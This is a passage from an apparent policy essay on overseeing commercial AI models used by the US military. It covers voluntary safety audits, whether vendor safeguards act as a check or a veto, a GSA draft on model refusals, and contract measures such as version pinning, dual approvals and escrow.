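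The outside audits are voluntary. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The White House was considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

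Auditors inside a company could look for faults in the training data and the records of who changed what, where the government has least access. How useful they are will depend on what the companies let them see, and the companies also hire them. The signatories include all three companies that supply models to GenAI.mil, but not Palantir, Amazon or Microsoft, which host models for the military.

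### Vendor safeguards as a check or a veto

Some see a vendor's safeguards as a check on government misuse, while others see them as a private veto over lawful military operations. Michael takes the second view, arguing in a remark quoted by Toh and Mullins that the military cannot put its rules "in the hands of one private company". Voters can remove a president, but they have no such power over a company's chief executive.

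The case for safeguards is first that "lawful" can cover a great deal and that officials often decide in secret what the law allows. It also rests on Amodei's doubts about Claude's reliability, his concern about gaps in surveillance law, and the danger of a coup by a head of state.

Toh and Mullins share Michael's concern about private power but want a different remedy. They argue that the government should rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee military AI, especially the data systems behind it, and accept the higher initial cost. That would weaken a vendor's veto, but Congress, the courts and the military's own lawyers would then have to check the government.

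GSA has already tried to abolish the veto, but it backed down. Its March draft barred AI systems from refusing a request because of a vendor's "discretionary policies", but did not require vendors to retrain their models. The ban would therefore have applied to filters and system prompts but left trained refusals in place. After companies objected, GSA dropped the ban and a license for "any lawful Government purpose", Pullin and colleagues report. GSA's June draft is thus closer to what Anthropic wanted than to what the Pentagon demanded.

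Most of the measures above avoid this dispute because they control changes to a model, not its uses. A vendor that must co-sign updates can delay them, but it cannot stop the military from using the installed version. The table combines what the two sides have already agreed to with what their interests suggest.

| Measure | Would the Pentagon accept it? | Would vendors accept it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
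| Several vendors | Yes; it is already policy | Yes, though each loses some business |
| Pinning and a long overlap between versions | Probably, if it can still get new models quickly | Yes, at a price |
| Two approvals for new weights | Yes; it already tests and approves new Claude versions | Anthropic has worked this way |
| Two approvals for filters and prompts | Probably | OpenAI might resist, since it kept full discretion over its safety stack |
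| Government-run routing and logs | Yes | Probably, unless they lose the ability to spot misuse |
| Escrow released on bankruptcy | Yes | Perhaps, if the copy is well guarded |
| Escrow released in a policy dispute | Yes | Almost certainly not |
| Rehearsed fallback | Yes, if it will pay for spare capacity | They have little say |
| Binding limits on lawful uses | It refused Anthropic's | Anthropic insists on two; Google accepted softer wording |

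No technical measure settles the dispute in the last row, where a vendor objects to a lawful use and the military insists on it. One of them has to give way, or they have to end the agreement. A contract can make that ending less dangerous by requiring the vendor to keep the installed version running for, say, six months after either side withdraws. This would give the Pentagon time to move its work without requiring the vendor to supply a new version for a use it opposes.
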